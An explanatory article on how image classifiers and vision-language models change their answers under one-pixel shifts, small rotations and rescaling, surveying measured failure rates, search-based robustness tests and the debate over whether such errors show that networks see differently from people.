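# Image classifier failures under small shifts, rotations and rescaling, and on naturally hard photographs

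## What the failures are and why they bear on how networks see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "golf ball" or "elephant". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled examples until the right labels come out. On standard tests these networks do about as well as people, and some do better. But a classifier may change its answer when somebody moves the picture by one pixel, turns it slightly or resizes it, and it may mislabel an unaltered photograph whose subject most people could name at once.

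Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, placed a photograph of a Kuvasz, a large white dog, inside a larger frame and filled the space around it with a simple automatic procedure. They then moved the photograph vertically in tiny steps and recorded the score that the network InceptionResNetV2 gave to the correct label at each position. A shift of a single pixel could make that score collapse, though a person would see no difference between the two pictures. Enlarging a picture of a lotion bottle by a similarly tiny amount had the same effect.

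The number that collapsed is a confidence score. The network gives each label on its list a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which that answer is correct. The labels and pictures usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories (Zhang, 2019, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*). InceptionResNetV2, the network that failed on the Kuvasz picture, was the most accurate of the three that Azulay and Weiss tested, with a top-1 accuracy of about 80% on ImageNet.

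All three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. A filter is a grid of weights a few pixels wide. Sliding it across the image produces a map of where a feature, such as an edge, occurs, and later layers slide more filters across those maps. Pooling and stride both shrink the maps. Pooling reduces each small patch to one number, either its average or its largest value. Stride is the step between the positions at which a layer keeps its outputs. With a stride of two, a layer keeps every second position in each direction and discards three quarters of the map.

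Vision-language models, newer systems that take an image and a text and answer in text, have the same trouble. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. On a sample of 560 questions, at least one of a handful of small sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar figure, 16–17% of images, for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B.

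### Why engineers expected shifts not to matter

The expectation goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which described an ancestor of today's convolutional networks. Fukushima wanted a network that would recognise a pattern wherever it appeared, because earlier models had treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. He used alternating layers of two kinds of artificial cell, S-cells and C-cells. S-cells are arranged in sheets, and all the cells in a sheet respond to the same feature, each at a different place. A C-cell takes its input from a group of neighbouring S-cells in a sheet and responds if any one of them does. When the pattern moves a little, a different S-cell in the group responds, so the C-cell still responds. Each further pair of layers tolerates a somewhat larger shift, until a single C-cell at the top covers the entire input.

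S-cells are the forerunners of convolutional filters, and C-cells of pooling. Fukushima simulated the design on an input of 16 by 16 cells, presenting the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each at random positions. He wrote that the last layer's response was then "not affected by the pattern's position at all". This was a strong result, but on a very small problem. The network also worked with all ten digits, but only if he carefully chose the settings and how he presented the digits. His layers also had fewer and fewer positions towards the top, a reduction that modern networks achieve with stride.

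The modern version of the reasoning has two steps. If a layer applies one filter everywhere and keeps every output, then moving the image moves the feature map by the same amount, which engineers call equivariance. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) confirms that this holds for convolution and pooling at a stride of one, apart from effects at the edges. If the network then adds up each final map over all positions, it discards the location and keeps only the amount of each feature. The network is then shift invariant, meaning that it gives the same output for an image and for the moved image. In symbols, F(X) = F(Shift(X)) for every shift. Zhang observes that people often take this property for granted. However, the reasoning holds for a network that keeps all positions, and a stride greater than one discards most of them.

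Even if the architecture did not guarantee invariance to small shifts, one would expect training to produce it. Engineers train classifiers with data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training pictures and keeping the labels unchanged. Cropping is a standard alteration. A common procedure scales a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a window of 224 by 224, which fits in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions. Azulay and Weiss point out that a network trained on such windows, chosen at random, is just as likely to receive a given training picture as the same picture moved by one pixel.

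Training may not make a network fully invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss call a system fully invariant only if its output stays the same when any pattern is shifted, including patterns unlike anything in the training set. A network can classify every training picture correctly in every position without meeting this definition, because the training procedure penalises only errors on the training pictures. The network may then handle shifts correctly for pictures that resemble those but fail on others.

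### The argument from errors to a different kind of vision

Fukushima had more in mind than a reading machine. He hoped that a network with the human ability to recognise patterns would give "a powerful clue" to how the brain does it, though he did not present the neocognitron as a complete model of the brain. Many researchers have since treated convolutional networks as candidate models of human vision. If a likeness in ability can count as evidence of a likeness in mechanism, then a striking difference in errors can count against it. The claim in dispute may be called the unlike-perception thesis: image-recognising networks reach their answers by a kind of visual processing that differs from human seeing. The argument for it runs:

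1. A network errs on a picture that a person would get right.
2. The error is not a mere slip. It comes from the way the network processes images, and not from some incidental limit on how it takes in the picture or gives its answer.
3. Therefore the network's visual processing differs in kind from a person's.

Researchers first built this argument on crafted attacks, which are images altered pixel by pixel, or generated from scratch, by a search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In the best-known example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda changed a network's label from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, take the confident labelling of such images to suggest that people and current networks classify in "fundamentally different ways". Veerabadran, Goldman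 and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, are more guarded and write that the phenomenon "may point to" a fundamental difference. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, question the inference that networks process images in an "alien" way.

In his survey *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Buckner quotes an early paper on adversarial attacks that likened the classifier to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". On that view, even the network's correct labels give a false impression of how it sees, and the attack only exposes this. Azulay and Weiss conclude much less from their shifted pictures. They write that networks generalise far less well than people, which is a claim about ability, and a system could process images in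 the same way as a person but do it much worse.

Shifted pictures and odd photographs entered the debate partly because of an objection to crafted attacks. The objection, which Azulay and Weiss mention, is that the alterations are often so unnatural that nobody should expect a network to ignore them. It applies less to errors that appear when a picture moves by one pixel. Such an error may be called an unconstructed failure, meaning an error on an unaltered image, or on one changed in an ordinary way that nobody designed to fool the classifier.

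Each part of the argument needs its own support, whichever kind of error it starts from. The first premise is about people, and writers often assume it without testing anyone. Zhou and Firestone noted in 2019 that surprisingly little work had tested how people respond to crafted images. Buckner adds that critics tend to judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence, based more on introspection than on experiment. The premise looks safe for a one-pixel shift, which people can hardly see, but for a difficult photograph researchers need to measure how people perform.

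The second premise rests on a distinction from linguistics, which Firestone (2020) uses in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, between what a system knows and what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, but someone who speaks only English and fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Machines also have limits that are incidental to what they know. For example, a classifier with a fixed list of labels must choose one, however badly they all fit, while a person can say "some sort of dog" or "no idea".

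The abrupt fall in the score for the Kuvasz does not look like a near-tie, the most obvious explanation for an error under a small shift. In a near-tie, two labels score almost the same to begin with, so any disturbance could swap them and the swap would mean little. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same point about their butterfly example, where the probability of "yes" moved by large amounts rather than just drifting across the halfway mark. This rules out one innocent explanation, but others remain possible.

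A difference in output, even a dramatic one, does not by itself establish a difference in kind. Firestone notes that one photograph of a dress looked black and blue to some people and white and gold to others, and nobody inferred that their brains were built on different principles. One also has to know what produced the difference and whether anything comparable happens in human vision. Firestone separates these issues from whether machines are intelligent, since a system might be intelligent and unlike us, or have vision like ours without being intelligent.

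### How much searching lies behind a failure

Researchers find the errors they report in several ways, which differ in how much searching or selecting they involve. Crafted attacks involve the most. The attacker may adjust every pixel separately, and the standard definition describes the input as "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Zhou and Firestone divide these inputs into perturbed images, like the panda, and fooling images, which are patterns that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels as a familiar object.

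A searched change keeps to natural alterations, such as rotations and shifts, but the experimenter tries many of them on each picture and reports the most damaging. With a fixed change the experimenter chooses one alteration in advance, say one pixel to the right, and applies it to every picture. The same movement can figure in either kind of test, and the two support different statements. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, write the difference down. Let f(I) be the classifier's output for image I, and let T(I, Δ) be that image after a shift Δ from some allowed set. The square brackets stand for 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not, and E stands for an average:

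consistency = E over I and Δ of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]

worst-case robustness = E over I of the minimum over Δ of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]

Consistency is the share of cases in which a randomly chosen shift leaves the output the same. Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose output stays the same under every shift in the set, so it can never be higher than consistency, and it tends to fall as the set grows. For DINOv2, a large network from Meta, Shifman and Weiss measured 95.9% consistency and 84.2% worst-case robustness at a shift size of nine pixels. A random shift changed the label about 4% of the time, but for about 16% of the images, at least one shift in the set changed it.

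Studies also differ in the kind of shift they use. Rosenfeld and colleagues used cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. These are mathematically convenient but never happen in a camera. Shifman and Weiss used realistic shifts, in which one edge of the scene leaves the picture and new scene enters at the other, as when somebody turns a camera very slightly.

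Selection can also shape test sets of unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, assembled a test set by downloading pictures and deleting those that ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled correctly. For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, and a second pass to vary the types of error left 1,452. From these, people picked 80 by hand, though they could have picked hundreds more. The team estimates that its own graduate students label about 90% of the finished set correctly, so the first premise holds for most of these pictures but not all.

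Azulay and Weiss chose the Kuvasz picture because it shows the effect well. It establishes that such collapses occur, but not how often. To find out how typical it was, they drew 200 ImageNet pictures at random.

Ordinary test photographs and video frames, taken as they come, involve the least selection by the experimenter. Azulay and Weiss include film of a polar bear that hardly moves from one frame to the next while the network's output changes sharply. Errors on single photographs do not always support the thesis. A network with a top-1 accuracy of 80% gets one test picture in five wrong, but some of those errors are between categories that people also confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore restricted their test set to 200 categories, because mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals much less about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

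## Tests that apply the same small shift or rescaling to every image

In an expanded version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss ran a fixed-change test to measure how often a one-pixel shift affects a classifier's output. They tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 photographs chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set, which engineers keep out of training. Three networks came from the software library Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), so the test included two separately trained copies each of VGG16 and ResNet50.

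Networks of this kind expect pictures of one fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, whereas photographs come in many sizes. Somebody has to crop or resize each photograph first, and Azulay and Weiss introduced their one-pixel changes at that stage. They prepared pairs of pictures in four ways:

- In the crop test, they cut a square of random size and position out of the photograph, as engineers do in training, and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. For the second picture they moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
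- In the black-frame test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placed it at a random position in a black frame of 224 by 224. For the second picture they moved it by one pixel.
- The filled-frame test was the same, except that they filled the black area with weighted averages of the neighbouring pixels.
- In the resizing test, they left the small photograph where it was in its black frame and changed its size by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

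The crop test most closely matches the training conditions, but it removes part of the scene, and the two pictures differ slightly at their borders. The other tests keep the whole photograph in both pictures, but the frame looks unnatural. Some ImageNet photographs already have black borders, however. Azulay and Weiss judged the difference imperceptible from looking at the pairs and did not run an experiment on people.

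They counted how often the top label changed between the two pictures of a pair. To guard against near-ties, they also measured how far the score of the original top label moved, up or down, averaged over all pairs. The table gives the results for five of the six networks; those for InceptionResNetV2 appear in their graphs.

| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black frame | Average score change, crop | Average score change, black frame |
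|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

The paper's headline figure, a chance of up to 30% that a one-pixel change alters the label, comes from small photographs in large frames. Under ordinary cropping, the rate was between 5% and 14%. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph and confirmed that it affects the rate. When the photograph nearly filled the network's input, a one-pixel shift or resizing changed the label about 10% of the time. When it was around 100 pixels in size, the rate rose to about 30% for the newer networks. Azulay and Weiss attributed this to how little the small, framed pictures resemble the training pictures, and they tested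 that explanation separately.

The framed tests show that the networks are not fully invariant. Azulay and Weiss point out that a fully invariant system would give the same answer even though it was not trained on small pictures in black frames. But because the networks had no such training, the crop figures are a better guide to how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs.

Even in the crop results, one of the two copies of ResNet50 changed its label more than twice as often as the other, although they share an architecture. The failure rate therefore depends on more than the architecture, and a single number for "convolutional networks" would be misleading.

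The near-total collapse in score for the Kuvasz picture is not typical of label changes. In the black-frame test, the Keras copy of ResNet50 changed its label for 29% of the pairs, and the average score change over all pairs was 0.093. Even if the score had not changed at all for the other 71%, the average change among the 29% would have been only about 0.32. The averages don't show how many of the label changes were near-ties.

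### Shifts like those of a turning camera

Shifman and Weiss asked whether newer and larger networks had overcome the problem. They produced realistic shifts by resizing each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and changing the position of a 224 by 224 crop. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object lies inside every possible crop.

The paper's abstract reports that a one-pixel shift can significantly change how leading models, such as DINOv2, represent about 40% of the test images. Its measurements also imply that a one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label only about 2% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they come from tests that choose the shift differently and count different things as a change of output.

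Consistency is the fraction of outputs that stay the same under a random shift. Worst-case robustness uses the most damaging shift instead. Subtracting either measure from 1 gives the corresponding rate of changed outputs.

In both formulas, f(I) can stand for the label, but Shifman and Weiss also used a stricter alternative. Before a network chooses a label, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, typically between 512 and 2,048 of them. Engineers call this list a representation and often build other programs on top of it. For each test picture, Shifman and Weiss found the picture with the most similar representation in a set of 1,300 pictures of the same category. If shifting the test picture led to a different match, they counted the output as changed.

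These are the four resulting rates for a one-pixel shift, for DINOv2 and for ResNet-50:

| What had to stay the same | Which one-pixel shift | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Random | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Label | Most damaging | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | Random | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Most damaging | 37.6% | 53.7% |

The nearest-neighbour test is very demanding. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, for example, several may resemble the test picture almost equally, so a tiny change in the representation can alter which one is nearest. The test shows that the representation is not constant, which matters to engineers who build on it, but not that the network misclassified the golf ball. The label rates are more relevant to the unlike-perception thesis, which concerns errors that people would not make.

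ResNet-50's rate of 5.5% for a random shift is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found in their crop test for the PyTorch version of the same network. The two teams used different photographs and moved them differently, so the agreement gives some confidence that this network changes its label in roughly one of every 17 shifts.

Larger shifts change labels more often, but mainly in the worst case. As the shift size grows from one pixel to nine, the chance that a random shift changes ResNet-50's label rises from 5.5% to 8.4%. The share of photographs for which at least one shift changes the label rises from 13.6% to 30.2%. This last figure is for ordinary crops under the most damaging of many shifts, so it measures something different from the 30% headline figure for small framed pictures.

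Training on more data does not seem to make a network more stable. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, and a random one-pixel shift changed its label 2.1% of the time. That is slightly less often than for DINOv2, which was trained on a far larger collection. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, and its label changed 5.6% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50's. The comparison with OpenCLIP is loose because Shifman and Weiss had to obtain its labels by a different method. Accuracy is a better guide to stability. ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 both label about 84% of the images correctly, compared with 77% for ResNet-50, and Shifman and Weiss note that accuracy contributes to stability when stability is measured by whether the label changes.

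The results also depend on the kind of shift. Shifman and Weiss also tested AFC, a network that other researchers had redesigned so that cyclic shifts cannot change its output. In the worst case, realistic one-pixel shifts still changed AFC's nearest neighbour for 10% of the images and its label for 2.7%. These rates are far lower than those of the unmodified networks, but they would be zero under cyclic shifts. A realistic shift replaces some pixels, whereas a cyclic shift keeps them all, so the network receives slightly different information.

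### Networks that cut the picture into patches

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into a grid of square patches and processes each patch as a unit. Moving the picture by a pixel slightly changes the contents of every patch. Shifman and Weiss slid the window sideways across a photograph of a black widow spider and plotted DINOv2's score for the correct label. The score rose and fell in regular waves, which they attribute to the grid.

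Small transformers show larger effects in cyclic tests. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that XCiT-Nano, an ordinary small vision transformer, changed its label for 16.3% of ImageNet test pictures after random cyclic shifts. The figure was 18% when the shifts could also move the picture by half a pixel. XCiT-Nano labelled 70.4% of the unshifted pictures correctly, but only 50.9% correctly under every whole-pixel shift in the test. These figures are not directly comparable with those for DINOv2, because XCiT-Nano is less accurate and a cyclic shift alters the picture differently.

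*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) tested the effect of the grid alone on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Ercan gave each network the same picture with the grid starting at four different positions, then realigned the four outputs and averaged them. When the networks had to assign every pixel to a category, averaging raised DINOv3's score from 48.8 to 49.6 out of 100 and DINOv2's from 43.8 to 45.2. Averaging four identical outputs would not have changed the scores, so the grid's position must have affected the output. The gains are small, and Ercan did not measure how often the label for a whole picture changes.

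### Shifts and rescaling in vision-language models

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same kind of test on vision-language models. They applied eight cyclic shifts to each picture, moving it left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels, and asked the same question each time. To compare models, they used NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that require different answers, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the picture. They tested the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first 560 NaturalBench images.

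In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani and colleagues applied the same eight shifts to pictures from SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than letting it write one.

Both teams report the share of all shifts that changed the classifier's answer and the share of images for which at least one of the eight shifts changed it. These two numbers are easy to confuse.

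| Model | Questions from | Answer changed, per shift | Images changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NaturalBench | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | NaturalBench | 8% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NaturalBench | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | SEED-Bench | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | SEED-Bench | 9.7% | 22.9% |
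| Gemma-3-12B | SEED-Bench | 14.5% | 35.5% |

Qwen3-VL-2B's instability is concentrated in a minority of images. If each shift had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the model's answer, at least one of the eight shifts would change it for about 40% of images. The actual figure was 16.8%, and on those images about three of the eight shifts changed the answer.

These seem to be mostly pictures the model is unsure about. Across all the alterations that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried, the stability of an answer correlated strongly (0.76) with the model's confidence in it. In their butterfly example the probability of "yes" swung widely, but many of the other changes probably began from an answer that the model only narrowly preferred.

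A changed answer is not always a new error. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 27,944 shifted pictures, and its answer changed on 6.2% of them. A right answer became wrong 694 times (2.5% of the shifts), a wrong answer became right 618 times, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points, so comparing accuracy before and after the shift hides most of the changes. The 6.2% rate, however, overstates the harm because it includes changes that didn't make a right answer wrong.

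Rescaling changed answers at similar rates. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shrank the pictures to 90% of their size, GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 6%. The open models ranged from 2% to 9%. Wani and colleagues also shrank their pictures to 90%, but then enlarged them back to the original size, which blurred them slightly. This changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer 7.9% of the time.

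Tilting a picture by 30 degrees is much more visible than shifting it by a few pixels, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that both changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time. Some smaller models were more sensitive to tilting, and Phi-3.5-Vision changed its answer 16% of the time.

### Wrapped edges and repeated runs

The cyclic shifts may have changed the correct answer for some tasks. Wrapping the image creates a seam, and an object that touched the edge may appear in two pieces on opposite sides. This hardly matters when the question is whether the picture contains a dog, but it could matter when the question is how many dogs there are or which one is furthest to the left.

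The seam left by wrapping the picture can explain little of the instability on SEED-Bench. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one shift changed the answer for 31% of the images with counting questions, 26% of those with questions about an object's location, 14% for the scene as a whole and 16% for what an object is. They also ran a test without wrapping, in which they added a border of up to 16 pixels or trimmed the same amount from every side. The figures, in the same order, were almost identical: 30%, 23%, 14% and 16%. Counting and locating objects may simply be harder for these models.

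As a check, Wani and colleagues also tested alterations that leave everything in the image in place. On 100 images from another collection, blurring changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer 8.0% of the time and stronger file compression changed it 7.4% of the time. Brightness and contrast adjustments each changed it 1.8% of the time or less.

A model might also change its answer when it receives the identical picture twice. Vision-language models normally pick their words partly at random. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched this off so that the model always chose the most probable word, which should make the answers repeatable for a model run on one's own computer. A commercial service can still give different answers to identical requests, and Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report sending GPT-4o or Gemini the same unaltered picture several times. Some of the 7% to 8% may therefore be unrelated to the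 shift.

Wani and colleagues carried out four runs and found that the rates differed very little between them. Each run used a different set of 3,500 images, so the agreement shows that the rate does not depend much on the choice of images. It does not test whether the model gives the same answer when the same input is repeated. Still, their method of comparing the probabilities of fixed options involves no random choice of words, and it produced a rate for Qwen3-VL-2B close to those of the commercial models. Noise therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the changes.

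### Whether larger models are steadier

Among ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate networks tended to keep their labels more often. Wani and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared small and large vision-language models from the same family. Gemma-3-12B answered 53% of the SEED-Bench questions correctly and Gemma-3-4B 47%, but a shift changed the larger model's answer 14.5% of the time, against 9.7% for the smaller. The gap was much narrower on MMMU, a set of harder questions from many academic subjects, where the larger model's answer changed 8.8% of the time and the smaller's 7.9%. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper boundaries between answers but no more stable internal representations.

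In Rosenfeld and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models, however, the larger model was slightly more stable. Shifts changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B 6% of the time and that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B 8% of the time. The differences are small and come from few model families, so the evidence hardly supports a general rule that larger models are worse, though size does not look like a reliable fix either.

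Comparisons between families are even less certain, because each model resizes pictures in its own way before processing them. LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces everything to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift of a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to little more than one pixel. This may partly explain why LLaVA has the lowest rate in the table. Wani and colleagues give the same warning about their results, and compare families only by which alterations affect them most.

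### Evidence on models from 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of small shifts or rescalings on the strongest current models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most capable systems in the tests above, are now old. Researchers still run shift tests on small open models. For example, *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) measures how a four-pixel shift affects the probability of the correct answer in the 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL.

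Two studies of newer systems address this question but don't settle it. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of pictures and asked whether both depicted the same thing. One picture could be as small as a tenth of the original size. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99.8% of the time with photographs. With handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, it was right 82.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 79.7%, although both were almost perfect on printed English letters. Both models also named the main object correctly in every pair of photographs when one of the two was rotated by a quarter turn or more. That test was lenient, because the models chose from only seven names and could also see the upright original. A model that can match two pictures of different sizes might also still change its answer to a difficult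 question when a picture moves by four pixels.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, measured how often recent models changed their answers, but they slightly altered the picture's exposure instead of moving it. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9.6% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 21.7%, and two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, in 47.6% and 62.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 91.8% of the original questions correctly, so most of its changes must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. These rates may be higher than a single random alteration would produce, because Jung and colleagues build their test sets by searching for variants that change a given model's answer.

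Their study also suggests how a trivial alteration can lead to a different answer. The models write out their reasoning before they reach a conclusion. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for the original and altered pictures until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The texts then diverged and ended in different answers. Jung and colleagues examined 2,775 such points of divergence in the output of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The probabilities of the two most likely next words or word fragments differed by less than 0.3 at 93% of these points, but at only 11.7% of the places where the texts agreed. When a model reasons in words, a changed answer can therefore begin where two phrasings are almost equally likely, even if both describe the picture accurately.

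## Searches for the rotation, shift or object pose that causes an error

A classifier might give a picture the same label after it is shifted one pixel to the right but a different label after it is rotated by four degrees. A test that applies only the one-pixel shift would miss this error, but a search over many shifts and rotations can find it.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, looked for the smallest change that alters the label. Their score for a classifier f on a picture I is:

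score(I) = minimum over τ of d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, subject to f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

Here τ is a combination of a shift, a rotation and a change of size, and I_τ is the transformed picture. The transformation e leaves the picture unchanged, and d is the distance between e and τ. Dividing by ‖I‖, the overall magnitude of the pixel values, makes scores comparable across pictures. A higher score means the classifier tolerates larger changes.

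Fawzi and Frossard measure the distance between the original picture and the altered one by going from one to the other in tiny steps and adding up the pixel differences along the shortest route. This puts shifts, measured in pixels, and rotations, measured in degrees, on a common scale. The distance also keeps growing as a small object moves further, whereas the direct pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures stops growing once the object no longer overlaps its old position. Their algorithm tries combinations of transformations in order of increasing distance and stops at the first that changes the label.

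They found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in tolerance. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, a convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the test pictures and a classifier with hand-designed filters misclassified 0.8%, but their tolerance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories, a three-layer network had a much higher score than a two-layer one, although its error rate was only slightly lower (22.7% against 25.0%). Even so, when a picture's score was average or lower, the version that fooled the three-layer network was hard to tell from the original.

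Exhaustive search is too slow for large networks. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*Geometric robustness of deep networks*, 2017) replaced it with a search that moves step by step in the direction that most weakens the current label. They applied it to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found small, sometimes imperceptible changes that fooled well-known networks. Within a family of networks, the deeper ones tolerated larger changes.

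### The worst of 775 rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, set limits in degrees and pixels, which are easier to interpret than a distance along a route. They rotate the picture by an angle θ around its centre and then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. A pixel at position (u, v) moves to:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

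v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The search covered rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size, or 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299. A grid within these limits combined five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 combinations. Neighbouring points on the ImageNet grid are 12 pixels or two degrees apart. In the strictest test, a picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all 775 combinations.

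Engstrom and colleagues also ran two milder tests. One applied a single random combination from the allowed range, and the other tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network on each dataset. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50.

| Pictures | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
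| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random change lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the changes found by the full search lower it by about 45. About 59% of the pictures that the network originally labelled correctly were misclassified under at least one combination on the grid. For most pictures, only a small part of the grid caused errors, but a significant minority were misclassified under at least a fifth of the combinations.

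Rotations lowered ImageNet accuracy more than shifts did. A random shift alone lowered it only to 73.2%, consistent with the low rates of label change in fixed-change tests, and the worst shift lowered it to 60.4%. A random rotation alone lowered it to 67.9%, and the worst rotation to 45.0%.

### Why following the gradient fails

Crafted attacks usually follow the gradient. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues applied the same procedure to the three numbers δu, δv and θ. After 200 steps, ImageNet accuracy was 63.1%, barely below the 63.4% for one random change, whereas ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more.

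As the picture turns and moves, the loss rises and falls many times, so a search that only moves toward higher loss gets stuck on the nearest low peak. The angles that fool a network are also scattered. It may misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at the next and misclassify it again further on. Earlier studies of pixel attacks had found that their loss peaks are mostly of similar height, so it matters little which one the search reaches.

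Engstrom and colleagues therefore doubt that the gradient method of Kanbak and colleagues finds changes close to the smallest one that fools the classifier. On MNIST, however, Kanbak and colleagues had compared their method with the exhaustive search, and the distances their method found were at most 9% larger. The exhaustive search is too slow for the same comparison on ImageNet.

### Lost scenery and black corners

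Rotating an image inside a fixed frame cuts off part of the scene and leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The network might then fail because part of the object is missing, or because few of its training images had black corners. Errors with either cause are weak evidence about how it handles rotation.

To test whether the errors came from scenery being cut off, the researchers placed each picture on a larger black canvas before altering it, and trained networks on these padded pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 46.6% for a random change and 15.4% for the worst of 775 changes, when it should have risen if missing scenery were the cause.

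They also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge, using CIFAR-10. An ordinary network still did about as badly in the worst case, getting 5.4% right with mirrored edges and 8.1% with black ones, so black corners do not explain the failures. But the black corners did affect what a network learned from training. A network trained on rotated pictures with black corners got 59.9% right in the worst case when the test pictures also had black corners, but only 40.6% when they had mirrored ones.

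### What a worst case is worth as evidence

A search can show that a network is not invariant to rotation for a given picture by finding one ordinary rotation that makes the network mislabel it, even if the network is right at every other angle. A random test can easily miss such a failure. The grid of 775 combinations may also miss some because it skips every shift between 0 and 12 pixels, so the true worst-case accuracy could be below 31%.

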